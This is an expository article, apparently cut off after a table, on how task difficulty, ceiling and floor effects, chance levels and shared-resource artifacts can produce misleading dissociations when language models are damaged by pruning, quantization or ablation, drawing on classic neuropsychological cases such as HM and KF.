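# Task difficulty, ceiling effects and resource artifacts in claimed dissociations of language model abilities

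## What a dissociation is and how language models are damaged to find one

A dissociation occurs when damage badly impairs one ability but leaves another intact or much less impaired. Brain researchers have used such patterns since the nineteenth century to work out which mental abilities depend on separate systems. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They damage a model, for instance by deleting some of the numbers it learned in training, and then test what it can still do. Much of this damage is a side effect of developers shrinking models to make them cheaper to run.

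A model asked which singer had a big number one in the 1960s with "Roses Are Red" may answer from memory, if the fact was in its training text, or find the name Bobby Vinton in a passage supplied in the prompt. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) deleted growing shares of several models' learned numbers and tested the models on both kinds of question. Accuracy stayed within 5 per cent of the intact models' level until 30 to 40 per cent of the numbers were gone when the models answered from memory, and until 50 to 60 per cent were gone when they had a passage to read. This difference suggests, but does not establish, that the models have separate mechanisms for storing facts and for using the prompt, and that the fact store is more fragile.

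That may be true, but copying a name from a page may also just be easier than remembering it, and an easy task can survive damage that disrupts a hard one even when both rely on the same mechanism. Neuropsychology, the study of mental abilities through brain damage, has debated for most of a century when a selective loss shows that two abilities rest on separate mechanisms and when it shows only that one task was easier to disrupt.

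### Association, single dissociation and double dissociation

The simplest pattern is an association, in which damage lowers two abilities together. This suggests that the abilities share something. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* gives the example of an injury that impairs calculating, assembling shapes and understanding grammatically complex sentences, all of which need spatial reasoning. An association can also arise when two separate systems lie next to each other in the brain, because an injury to one nearly always reaches the other (Davies, 2010, *Double Dissociation*).

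In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task and spares another. The most famous case is the patient HM. In September 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both of HM's temporal lobes to relieve severe epilepsy. HM's intelligence did not suffer (his IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 after). But Scoville and Milner (1957) report in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* that he could no longer form lasting memories. Half an hour after lunch with Brenda Milner, he could not name anything he had eaten or even remember eating. On a standard test of learning word pairs, he scored zero on the hard pairs and did not improve with practice.

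HM's short-term memory, which holds a few items for seconds, still worked. His digit span, the longest string of digits he could repeat back, was six forwards and five backwards. Scoville and Milner also noted that their worst-affected patients could remember a three-figure number for several minutes, as long as nobody distracted them.

HM's case alone does not show that short-term and long-term memory are separate systems. In the standard theory of the 1960s, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needed everything short-term memory needed and something more. HM might have lost only that additional part. He could also have had a single damaged memory system that could still repeat a few digits but failed at the harder task of keeping a word pair.

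The patient KF made both replies much less convincing. KF was 28 and had injured the left side of his brain in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. Warrington and Shallice (1969), in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, measured his digit span at two, though on some attempts it was one or none. He repeated 12 of 20 two-digit strings correctly but only one of 20 four-digit strings. On the word-pair test that HM had failed, however, KF scored 14.5, close to the average of 15.72 for healthy people in their twenties. He learned a list of ten words in seven trials (healthy volunteers took nine on average) and recalled seven of the words two months later. If new memories had to pass through the store that digit span measures, KF should have learned very little. Davies reports that when Tim Shallice first heard of the case, he thought it was theoretically impossible.

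HM and KF form a double dissociation, meaning two cases with opposite patterns of loss. Difficulty can explain either patient's results alone, but it does not easily explain both. If word pairs are the harder test, KF should have failed them before he failed to repeat two digits, and if digit span is harder, HM should have failed it before he failed word pairs.

Other patients showed the same two patterns. *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, a first-hand account of the period, describes a group of amnesic patients whose short-term memory was preserved across a range of tests, and a small group with KF's pattern. Sceptics have since objected that patients like KF are too rare to be reliable evidence, or that they have subtle problems with words that earlier studies missed. In response, *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients* (Bormann,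 Seyboth and colleagues, 2025) reports nine patients who had short spans for digits, letters and words but normal perception, comprehension and production of words.

### Lashley's mazes and Teuber's second case

The worry about difficulty predates research on HM. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) described rats that had learned a maze and then lost part of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Destroying more than 15 per cent of the cortex seriously disturbed the habit of running a complex maze, but the habit of running a simpler one survived the loss of as much as 50 per cent.

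A rat that has lost 30 per cent of its cortex does badly in the complex maze but runs the simple one as before, which is a single dissociation. Lashley found that equal amounts of damage did equal harm to the maze habit, whichever part of the cortex he destroyed. He concluded that one area can serve tasks of different complexity, and that damage to it impairs the complex ones first. Someone who saw only that rat might instead have looked for a brain centre for complex mazes. Similarly, monkeys that had lost their frontal or parietal lobes could still open simple puzzle boxes, but not a box that combined the same latches.

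The maze figures are less precise than they look, because Lashley had no long series of mazes graded by difficulty and drew part of the comparison from another researcher's animals. But the argument that a single system, damaged anywhere, can lose one task and keep another does not depend on the exact percentages.

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber asked for stronger evidence than a single dissociation. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Even if it leaves the ability to do so by touch intact, Teuber wrote, that "might indicate merely that visual discrimination is more vulnerable to temporal lesions". He wanted a second case, in which damage elsewhere in the brain impaired discrimination by touch but not by sight. If one task were simply more fragile than the other, the same task would fail first in both cases. Teuber called the two opposite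 results together a double dissociation.

In *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) find the idea of a dissociation in the work of the French physician Bouillaud in 1825, and credit Teuber with the first clear working definition. Teuber also called a double dissociation conclusive proof, a claim later writers rejected. Davies treats it instead as an argument to the best available explanation, which a better explanation could overturn. The choice of scores to compare also matters, because some loosely defined double dissociations can come from damage to a single system.

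### What there is to damage in a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible next token is. It does this using numbers called weights, which training adjusts gradually until the predictions are good. A small model today has around a billion weights, few of which mean anything individually. The weights form large tables, called matrices, and each matrix turns one list of numbers into another.

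The model represents every token as such a list and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it, so the list accumulates information from layer to layer. Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers.

Most layers have two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and its units are attention heads. For each token, a head computes how much to draw on each earlier token and carries over information mainly from those it weights heavily. This can bring a name from a supplied passage to the position where the answer has to appear. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. Its units are called neurons, though they only loosely resemble brain cells. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Some researchers link attention to the use of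 the prompt and feed-forward neurons to stored facts. Damage experiments are one way to test that link, so assuming it when interpreting their results would be circular.

### Untargeted damage

Untargeted damage affects the whole model and is not aimed at any one ability. Wang and Bagci (2026) used seven kinds of it in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, covering most of the kinds used in the literature.

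Four of the damage methods are random. Noise adds a small random amount to every weight in the layers, scaled to the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. At a noise level of 0.1, a matrix whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.002. Random zeroing sets a chosen share of the weights to zero. Neuron ablation disables a random share of the feed-forward neurons by zeroing their outgoing weights. Layer removal takes out whole layers, here any except the first and last. The model can still work to a degree because each layer only adds to the running list, so the next layer still receives a list of the right shape.

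The other three are compression methods that engineers use. Pruning deletes weights that seem to matter little. The crudest version deletes the smallest weights, but a small weight on a strong input can matter more than a large weight on a weak one. The pruning method Wanda therefore scores each weight by its size times the typical strength of its input. A weight of 0.5 on an input of strength 0.2 scores 0.1, while a weight of 0.1 on an input of strength 3 scores 0.3, so Wanda would delete the larger weight first. In one 7-billion-weight model, deleting half the weights with Wanda raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 30 per cent, while deleting the smallest half of the weights instead raised it more than a hundredfold. Another pruning method, SparseGPT, also adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones.

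Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Models commonly use 16 bits per weight. With 4 bits, each weight in a group is rounded to one of 16 values, and with 2 bits, to one of four. GPTQ, the quantization method in Wang and Bagci's study, rounds the weights column by column and adjusts the remaining weights to offset the error so far.

Pruning and quantization of this sort use a sample of general web text to decide which weights can be removed or stored less precisely with little damage to the model. They still count as untargeted here, along with noise, since nobody chooses weights because they seem to serve a particular ability, such as arithmetic or grammar.

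### Targeted ablation

In targeted ablation, researchers disable components because they seem to serve a particular ability. Several recent studies choose which abilities to target based on aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier, trained on clinical data, that sorts a model's output by type of aphasia to guide the choice of what to lesion. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) targets groups of neurons in ordinary models and "experts" in mixture-of-experts models, which have many of these sub-networks but use only a few for any one token.

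Some experiments fall in between. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of one weight matrix at a time, covering seven matrix types across the layers of five small models. Each lesion is local, but its location was not chosen for a suspected function. Roll and colleagues also warn that zeroing parts of a model can put it into states unlike any that occurred in training, which applies to nearly all of this work. They therefore treat the resulting errors as a stress test of the model, not as a readout of what the missing part normally does.

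Whether damage is targeted affects which argument a researcher can make. Pruning more and more weights from across a whole model resembles Lashley's experiment, which removed increasing amounts of tissue from no particular place. Such pruning can show which task fails first. Teuber's argument needs a second lesion somewhere else, which targeted ablation can supply directly. Two untargeted methods might also produce opposite patterns of loss, but a researcher would have to test that.

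### What counts as a patient

In these experiments, a patient corresponds to one model with one kind of damage at one dose. The dose is the share of weights zeroed, the number of layers removed, the level of noise or the number of bits. Llama 3.2-1B with 50 per cent of its weights zeroed and the same model with 60 per cent zeroed count as two patients. Such patients are easy to create. Wang and Bagci tested more than 1,100 damaged conditions, and Roll and colleagues tested 2,528 lesions.

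There is no obvious way to equate doses of different kinds of damage, such as deleting 50 per cent of the weights and rounding them to 3 bits. For most kinds of damage, Wang and Bagci therefore increased the dose until a model's average score on a set of calibration questions fell to fixed levels, from 0.95 down to 0.08 on a scale where guessing counts as zero. Two random draws of the same size damage different weights, which can change the result, so they ran each random condition with three draws.

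Models have some advantages over people in the study of dissociations. Neuropsychologists must assume that HM's and KF's memories worked in the same way before their injuries, but two copies of one model are known to have worked in the same way before they were damaged. A damaged model also doesn't recover or find new strategies unless someone trains it again, whereas KF might have done so in the eleven years between his accident and his tests.

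A second assumption, that damage only removes and never adds, fits less well. SparseGPT and GPTQ both change weights that they keep, so the damaged model differs from the original by more than the missing parts.

Jin and colleagues' pruned models are like a series of patients with the same kind of damage at increasing severity. They all lose recall from memory before they lose the ability to use a supplied passage. The series has no counterpart to the patient KF, which would be a pruned model that still recalls facts but can no longer use the passage it is given.

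## How one shared resource can make a deficit look selective

A single mechanism could explain why Jin and colleagues' pruned models lost the ability to recall facts before the ability to find them in a passage, if recall depends more heavily on that mechanism. Davies repeats a similar example from Tim Shallice, of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are more demanding, so a weakened reading system fails on them first, and hardly anyone would infer that the brain has separate reading systems for common and rare words.

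Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, compare this with walking and running. Many people who walk normally can hardly run because running needs more breath and stamina, even though both activities use the same parts of the body.

Shallice calls a dissociation explained this way a resource artifact. *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 1991) lists it among several ways that inferences from single patients can go wrong, along with differences between people before their injuries and reorganisation afterwards. He did not think these problems were fatal, because findings from patients and healthy people agreed so well in the best-studied areas. Research on damaged language models is too young to have shown such agreement, so the artifact needs more attention there.

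### Performance/resource curves

A resource is any capacity that damage reduces and performance depends on, whatever it is physically. In a brain, it might be attention or the number of healthy neurons. A task's performance/resource curve plots the score on that task against the amount of resource left. The only assumption is that the score never falls as the resource increases, so the curve can be flat in some places and steep in others.

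Suppose two tasks depend on the same system, damage to that system reduces a single resource, and the tasks have different performance/resource curves. If the curves are far enough apart at some level of the resource, a system damaged to that level will do well on one task and badly on the other. This is a single dissociation, even though no part of the system serves only one of the tasks.

For example, the score on Task I might stay at 95 per cent as long as at least half the resource is left, then fall in a straight line to 0 when a quarter is left. The score on Task II might equal the percentage of the resource left.

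| Resource left | Task I (per cent) | Task II (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (intact) | 95 | 100 |
| 0.7 (system A) | 95 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 57 | 40 |
| 0.3 (system B) | 19 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 25 |

When the system loses half the resource, its score on Task I stays the same and its score on Task II falls by half. A researcher who tested only this system might well conclude that the damage affected a part that serves Task II.

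### Two degrees of damage that imitate a double dissociation

Systems A and B in the table differ only in how much damage they have, but they look like stronger evidence. System A does better on Task I than on Task II (95 against 70), and system B does better on Task II than on Task I (30 against 19). This is a within-system double dissociation, since each comparison is between two scores of the same damaged system, and it resembles the opposite patterns of HM and KF. The curves cross when about 34 per cent of the resource is left, so a moderately damaged system does better on Task I and a severely damaged one does better on Task II.

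Davies discusses a proposal to count a dissociation only if the difference between a patient's two scores is statistically significant. With 10,000 questions in each test, the gaps of 25 and 11 points would meet this standard even though they come from one resource. A single resource can produce both gaps because A beats B on both tasks, as a less damaged copy of the same system would. To rule out a single resource, A must beat B on one task and B must beat A on the other, which is a crossover double dissociation.

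Another possible remedy is to require each patient's better score to fall within the normal range and the worse one below it. Davies points out that this can fail too. Suppose the normal range on Task II starts at 70, and two patients would both average 70 over many tests. On a single test, one might score 69 and count as impaired, while the other scores 71 and counts as normal. If the first patient is normal on Task I and the second is not, the pair meets the definition even though their difference on Task II is due to chance.

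Bates and colleagues give a similar illustration with two imaginary patients and three tasks that all depend on one capacity. One patient has 75 per cent of that capacity left and the other has 30 per cent. Scores on the first task fall in proportion to the capacity lost. Scores on the second follow an S-shaped curve and hardly change until about 30 per cent of the capacity is gone. The patient with 75 per cent left does better on the second task than on the first, and the patient with 30 per cent left does worse. Scores on the third task stay near the top until most of the capacity is gone, so both patients seem to have kept that ability entirely. Someone who saw only the scores could easily infer three separate abilities.

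These shapes are plausible. Bates and colleagues note that researchers often assume a proportional relation, but that it is fairly rare in research on attention and performance, where plateaus and S-shapes are common. They also warn that healthy volunteers who score close to 100 per cent on every task reveal almost nothing about these curves. Similarly, an intact language model's scores show only where each curve starts, so a researcher has to damage the model by several different amounts to trace the rest.

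### What a single resource rules out

A shared resource explains almost nothing about a single patient's two scores if researchers can draw whatever curves they like to relate performance to the resource. Some pair of curves will always fit the two scores, so drawing them afterwards shows only that the scores don't require separate systems.

The shared-resource explanation makes more specific predictions once the curves are known. In the table, a system that scores 40 on Task II has 0.4 of the resource left, so it should score 57 on Task I. If a newly damaged system scored 40 on Task II but 90 on Task I, and chance could not account for the difference, the explanation would be wrong for those curves.

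If all the tasks depend on a single resource, a system with more of it must do at least as well on each one, even if we don't know the curves relating the resource to scores. Plotting each system's score on one task against its score on another should therefore give points that never fall from left to right, apart from random error. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed looking for violations of this rule rather than for dissociations. They argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations, but cannot make one task's score rise and then fall as the other's rises.

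This stricter standard makes a large practical difference. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, applied it to experiments that changed task conditions for healthy people instead of studying brain damage. In one experiment they re-examined, volunteers judged whether arguments were logically valid, with or without time pressure. Under pressure, their judgments depended more on whether the conclusion was believable and less on whether the argument was valid. Many psychologists took this as a sign of two kinds of reasoning, one fast and one slow. But when Stephens and colleagues plotted how often volunteers accepted each kind of argument under pressure against how often they accepted it without pressure, the points lay very close to a single rising curve, so one variable, such as how strong an argument seems, could account for all of them.

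Stephens and colleagues did the same for experiments from nine papers on reasoning and 28 on category learning, which supporters of two-system theories had cited as important evidence. Many of the apparent dissociations disappeared, including most of those for category learning. This doesn't show that a single process is at work, because two separate systems that are always damaged together would also give points on one rising curve. Points that clearly depart from the curve, however, are evidence against a single resource.

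### Finding the resource in a damaged language model

Researchers can count the parameters left in a language model after they damage it, but the count is a poor measure of the remaining resource because some parameters matter far more than others. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling 24 selected parameters in RoBERTa, an older language model, raised its prediction error almost fourfold, while disabling 24 random ones had almost no effect.

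Researchers also can't find the important weights just by looking for large ones. According to *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), a handful of "super weights" are critical in the OLMo models, but zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B does no measurable harm. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a similar contrast with channels, which are single positions in the list of numbers that passes through the layers. Removing the strongest channel from LLaDA-8B made the model repeat itself endlessly, whatever the prompt. Doing the same to Llama-3.1-8B only slightly lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems.

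A more promising measure converts compression into an equivalent loss of size. *Compression Scaling Laws* (2025) calls this the effective parameter count and uses it for both deleted weights and weights stored with fewer bits. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (Panferov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) gives each storage format a capacity between 0 and 1, predicted from how accurately the format can store random numbers. If a format has a capacity of 0.6, a model with 100 million weights in that format should learn to predict text about as well as an ordinary model with 60 million. When a model combines two kinds of compression, its capacity is roughly the product of their separate capacities.

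This measure is close to what a resource should be, since it puts very different treatments on one scale. But Panferov and colleagues tested small models of 30 to 200 million weights and compressed them throughout training, so the models could learn to work within their limits. Pruning a model after training doesn't let it adapt this way. The measure also predicts a model's overall error at predicting text, and two tasks could depend on that error in different ways.

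Chater and Ganis make the deeper objection that no single number may be able to describe the damage. They studied a small electronic circuit in which they knew the effect of every fault. One of its components, an AND gate, has two inputs and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the gate breaks and always outputs 0, it is wrong for one of the four possible combinations of inputs. If it breaks and copies its first input, it is also wrong for one, but the first fault blocks every signal while the second lets through signals that the gate should have stopped. Chater and Ganis found that equally severe faults could have very different effects on the circuit's two tasks.

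That is a good reason not to assume that every kind of damage reduces the same resource. The resource explanation can still be useful, because it requires only that one number be enough to account for a particular set of scores. Researchers don't have to measure the resource in physical units. Stretching or squeezing the horizontal axis of a performance/resource curve changes the curve's shape but not which of two systems has more of the resource. When a researcher prunes a model in steps, the share of weights deleted can rank the damaged models by resource, even if the resource falls slowly at first and quickly later, but it can't rank a pruned model against a quantized one.

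For a single kind of damage to a language model, researchers can measure the performance curves that neuropsychologists usually have to imagine. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* by varying the number of bits per weight. Averaged over five multiple-choice tests, Qwen3 models scored close to guessing at 2 bits and reached a usable level at 3. Extra bits beyond that added little, so the curve has the same plateau and cliff as Task I.

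Zhou and colleagues then fitted separate curves for recalling facts, applying knowledge and reasoning. With the model's size and the other settings fixed, their formula is

−ln(score) = *c* × (log₂ *bits*)^β,

where guessing counts as a score of zero, *c* is a constant for each kind of task, and a more negative β means that the task is more sensitive to lost bits. For Qwen3, β was −0.964 for recall, −0.982 for application and −1.356 for reasoning. Suppose that all three tasks score 0.60 at 4 bits. The formula then predicts that at 3 bits recall and application fall to about 0.53 and reasoning to about 0.50. For Llama-3 models, where the three values of β were closer together, the same calculation gives 0.48, 0.49 and 0.47.

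Those differences are fairly small, and even large ones would be compatible with a single resource. A resource artifact can occur only if different tasks have different curves, so finding different curves isn't evidence against one.

When researchers know how a model was damaged, they can also check the assumption that having less of a resource never improves performance. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and retrained the rest. One of the resulting models scored 77.6 per cent on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a word in a sentence refers to, compared with about 74 per cent for the intact model. The retraining may explain the improvement, which is a reason to separate the effects of damage and retraining when testing for a single resource.

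### Difficulty and fragility

A task is difficult if the intact system scores low on it, and fragile if the score falls quickly under damage. People often summarise the resource artifact by saying that damage affects harder tasks first, which is true of rare words but confuses difficulty with fragility. In the worked example, Task I is slightly more difficult than Task II (the intact system scores 95 and 100 respectively), yet losing half the resource leaves the Task I score unchanged and halves the Task II score. Fragility also depends on existing damage, because losing the next quarter of the resource reduces the Task I score to zero.

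In real models too, damage can lower scores more on an easier task than on a harder one. Intact Qwen2.5-7B scores 89 per cent on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren, and about 74 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. By that measure, MMLU is harder. Shrestha and colleagues removed the last quarter of the model's layers and retrained it on a standard set of instructions and answers. Its MMLU score fell to 57 per cent, while its GSM8K score fell to 1 per cent. Guessing earns 25 per cent on MMLU, so the damaged model kept nearly two thirds of its lead over guessing on that test.

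One likely reason is that a word problem takes several steps, and a single mistake can spoil the answer. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it solves about 90 per cent of such problems. If damage lowers accuracy on each step to 90 per cent, it solves only 35 per cent. The same damage would lower accuracy on a one-step question from 99 to 90 per cent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this build-up of errors makes reasoning more sensitive to lost bits. It probably doesn't fully explain the results for the pruned models, since Shrestha and colleagues found that removing layers also made models worse at simple sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, which they had to answer with a single digit.

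Fragility also depends on the kind of damage. Shrestha and colleagues also removed the layers of Qwen that changed their input least, instead of the last layers, and retrained the model on the same data. This version scored 36 per cent on MMLU and 9 per cent on GSM8K, which was worse on MMLU but better on GSM8K than the version without its last layers. Loss of a single shared resource could not produce that reversal, although the retraining again makes it hard to tell how much of it was due to the damage itself.

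Two tasks can also be equally difficult for an intact model but differ in how easily damage disrupts them. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) took questions that intact Qwen3-8B answered correctly both in its own words and as multiple choice. They then used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the model's weights. For 39 per cent of the Swahili questions and 12 per cent of the English ones, the pruned model could no longer write the correct answer but still picked it from four options.

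Producing an answer and recognising it need not depend on separate mechanisms, because one quantity, the strength of the correct answer, could explain why the model fails at the first and succeeds at the second. Wen and colleagues found that, for questions of this kind, the first token of the correct answer had typically fallen from first place to third or fourth among the model's roughly 152,000 possible tokens. That is enough to spoil a written answer, because the model writes whichever token is most likely. In a multiple-choice question, the correct answer only has to beat three alternatives, and the tokens that overtook it may not be among them. Some of the multiple-choice successes must also be lucky guesses, but guessing would not explain why the correct token stayed so close to the top.

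Before the pruning, an answer counted as correct whether it was barely or far ahead of the alternatives, so the perfect scores in both formats did not show how much each answer could be weakened before it became wrong.

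## How ceilings, floors, chance levels and scoring rules distort a comparison

The answer margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most probable wrong one, determines how far an answer can weaken before it becomes wrong. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.50 and the most probable wrong option 0.45, the margin is ln(0.50/0.45), or about 0.1. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.01, the margin is about 4.6. Damage that lowers both margins by 1 makes the first answer wrong but leaves the second correct.

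### The reserve behind a near-perfect score

Suppose that every question on a test has two options, and that a model's margins vary from question to question along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation 1. The model is right whenever the margin is above zero. Damage then adds a random amount to each margin, zero on average and with standard deviation *s*. Independent random amounts add their variances, so the new margins have a standard deviation of √(1 + *s*²), and the share of them above zero is

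accuracy = Φ(μ/√(1 + *s*²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *x*. For a test with a mean margin of 2 and another with a mean margin of 4, the formula gives these scores:

| Noise added by damage (*s*) | Mean margin 2 (per cent correct) | Mean margin 4 (per cent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (intact) | 97.7 | 99.997 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 99.8 |
| 2 | 81.4 | 96.3 |
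| 3 | 73.6 | 89.7 |
| 10 | 57.9 | 65.5 |

The intact scores differ by about 2 points. At a noise level of 3, the small-margin score has fallen by 24 points and the large-margin score by 10, although the damage to both was identical. The size of the apparent dissociation also depends on the noise level. The gap between the scores is widest in the middle of the table and narrows as both fall towards 50 per cent, the level of guessing. If a researcher tests only one noise level, the apparent size of the dissociation therefore depends partly on which level they choose.

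More questions would help only a little. On 200-question tests with mean margins of 3, 4 and 6, an intact model would most likely answer everything correctly (even at 3, the expected number of errors is about 0.3). At a noise level of 3, accuracy on the same three tests would be about 83, 90 and 97 per cent, an order that no one could have predicted from the intact scores.

Random noise describes mild damage better than severe damage. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured the gap between a model's two most likely next tokens, regardless of which was correct, before and after many kinds of compression. Where the gap was small at first, compression narrowed it about as often as it widened it (in a typical case, 50.4 per cent of the changes were towards a switch), which fits the noise model. But when Felicio rounded weights to 2 bits,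 94 to 100 per cent of the decisions changed. The lesson about reserve doesn't depend on the noise model. If damage lowered every margin by 1, the small-margin test would fall to 84 per cent and the large-margin test to 99.9 per cent.

Noise can also turn wrong answers right, which hides damage by offsetting the correct answers that are lost. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that six quantization schemes changed accuracy by at most 2 per cent on seven tests, while up to 13.6 per cent of the answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Llama2-70b, stored in 4 bits, changed 5.0 per cent of its correct answers on the MMLU exam and 13.2 per cent of its incorrect ones, which usually had a smaller lead over the next option. A model that scores in the middle of a test's range can therefore lose many correct answers and gain almost as many.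 Near the ceiling, few wrong answers are left to turn right, so the score reflects nearly all of the losses.

### When the healthy comparison group is at the ceiling

Neuropsychologists have met the ceiling problem when the healthy volunteers they compare patients with score near the maximum. Many studies ask whether brain damage can impair people's ability to name living things, such as animals and fruit, separately from their ability to name objects, such as tools and vehicles. In one test of the comparison method, 18 people with Alzheimer's disease named 64 simple line drawings, of which healthy older volunteers named about 96 per cent correctly. A standard comparison with the volunteers found a disproportionate loss for living things in six patients and for objects in none.

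The same patients then named 120 harder colour pictures, of which the volunteers named about three quarters correctly. By the same comparison, 14 patients now showed a disproportionate loss for objects and none showed one for living things. Four of the six patients who had seemed to have trouble with living things now seemed to have trouble with objects instead.

The reversal can occur because the comparison expresses a patient's score as a number of standard deviations below the volunteers' average. On the line drawings, the volunteers' scores had a standard deviation of 4.3 points for living things and 7.2 for objects. A patient who named 60 per cent of each would be 8.3 standard deviations below average on living things but only 4.9 below on objects, and so could seem to have a selective loss despite equal scores. A ceiling reduces the spread of healthy scores, and may reduce it more for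 one category than for the other.

The harder pictures may not give an accurate diagnosis either. Among the female controls, scores on that set varied much more for living things than for objects, which biases the comparison toward finding object deficits instead. Some patients were also close to the floor. One named three of the 60 living things and six of the 60 objects, yet still counted as worse at objects. A stricter statistical test cut the number of apparent object deficits from 14 to 10. The experiment does show that changing the pictures can reverse the diagnosis.

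*Categories, Controls and Ceilings* argues that claiming a category-specific loss requires healthy controls who score below the ceiling, and reports that no study in the literature on these losses had such controls. A similar doubt applies to people who can't recognise faces but seem to recognise objects normally, since healthy people find both tasks easy. For that reason, *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* tested its patient, DY, on naming faces and objects that had been adjusted to be equally difficult.

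In damage experiments on language models, the intact model takes the place of the healthy volunteers. Its scores are increasingly likely to be near the ceiling, because new models now often reach the top of a benchmark soon after the benchmark is released.

### Floors and guessing

Guessing on a four-option test gets 25 per cent of the answers right on average, so a model that falls from 60 to 40 per cent loses more than half of its margin above chance, but only a third of its raw score. The next table compares this test with one on which the model has to write the answer itself and lucky guesses are too rare to matter.

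| | Four options | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact score (per cent) | 60 | 60 |
| Damaged score (per cent) | 40 | 36 |
| Points lost | 20 | 24 |
| Intact score above chance | 35 | 60 |
| Damaged score above chance | 15 | 36 |
| Share of above-chance score lost | 57 per cent | 40 per cent |

Measured in points, the free answers suffered more. Measured by the share of the above-chance score, the four-option test did. The chance-corrected score behind the bottom row is

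(damaged score − chance)/(intact score − chance),

which is 0.43 for the four-option test and 0.60 for the free answers. Guessing counts as zero on this scale and the intact model's score counts as one.

The correction assumes that a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest, so its score on a four-option test is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 60 per cent then means that it can answer 47 per cent of the questions, and a score of 40 per cent means that it can answer 20 per cent. A model that falls from 60 to 40 per cent has therefore lost the ability to answer 27 per cent of the questions, compared with 24 per cent on the free-answer test, so the order of the two losses reverses even without dividing by the intact score.

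Real models don't always fit this theory. A model that can rule out two of the four options without knowing the answer will guess right half the time, and the formula credits it with knowledge it has only in part. A badly damaged model may also choose the same letter every time. If B is correct for 30 per cent of the questions, a model that always chooses B scores 30 per cent, and the correction treats the 5 points above chance as ability.

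Chance correction also becomes unreliable when the intact model scores close to chance. A fall from 30 to 28 per cent on a four-option test removes 40 per cent of the above-chance score, but with 1,000 questions a difference of 2 points can easily be luck. Raw scores near the floor can instead make an ability look spared. Suppose that damage lowers a model's score from 90 to 60 per cent on an easy quiz, and from 27 to 25 per cent on a very hard four-option exam. The intact model had almost no expertise to lose, so these results don't show that the damage destroyed basic knowledge and spared expertise.

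### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Ceilings and floors are part of a wider problem. Accuracy only indirectly measures what a researcher wants to know about, so equal differences in accuracy need not reflect equal differences in the thing being studied. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from driving. Over 100 kilometres, driving 10 kilometres an hour faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 kilometres an hour, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60.

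In statistics, an interaction means that the effect of one variable depends on another. A single dissociation is an interaction between damage and task, because the damage lowers performance more on one task than on the other. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained why many interactions of this sort can't support conclusions about the mind. He imagined a memory experiment with two conditions, in which people answered questions after 5 or 20 seconds. Accuracy was lower after the longer delay in both conditions, but it fell further in one, and one would naturally conclude that people forgot faster in that condition.

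Loftus then drew four curves that might relate the quality of a memory to the probability of a correct answer. All four rose throughout and fitted the data. Two implied that forgetting was faster in the condition where accuracy had fallen more, the third that it was equally fast in both conditions, and the fourth that it was faster in the condition where accuracy had fallen less. Nobody could say which conclusion was true without knowing the right curve.

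The same thing can happen with two tests of a damaged model. In the invented example below, both tests are free-answer, and the odds are the number of right answers per wrong answer.

| | Intact (per cent) | Damaged (per cent) | Points lost | Odds before and after | Log-odds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 90 | 50 | 40 | 9 to 1, then 1 to 1 | 2.2 |
| Spelling | 99 | 91.7 | 7.3 | 99 to 1, then 11 to 1 | 2.2 |

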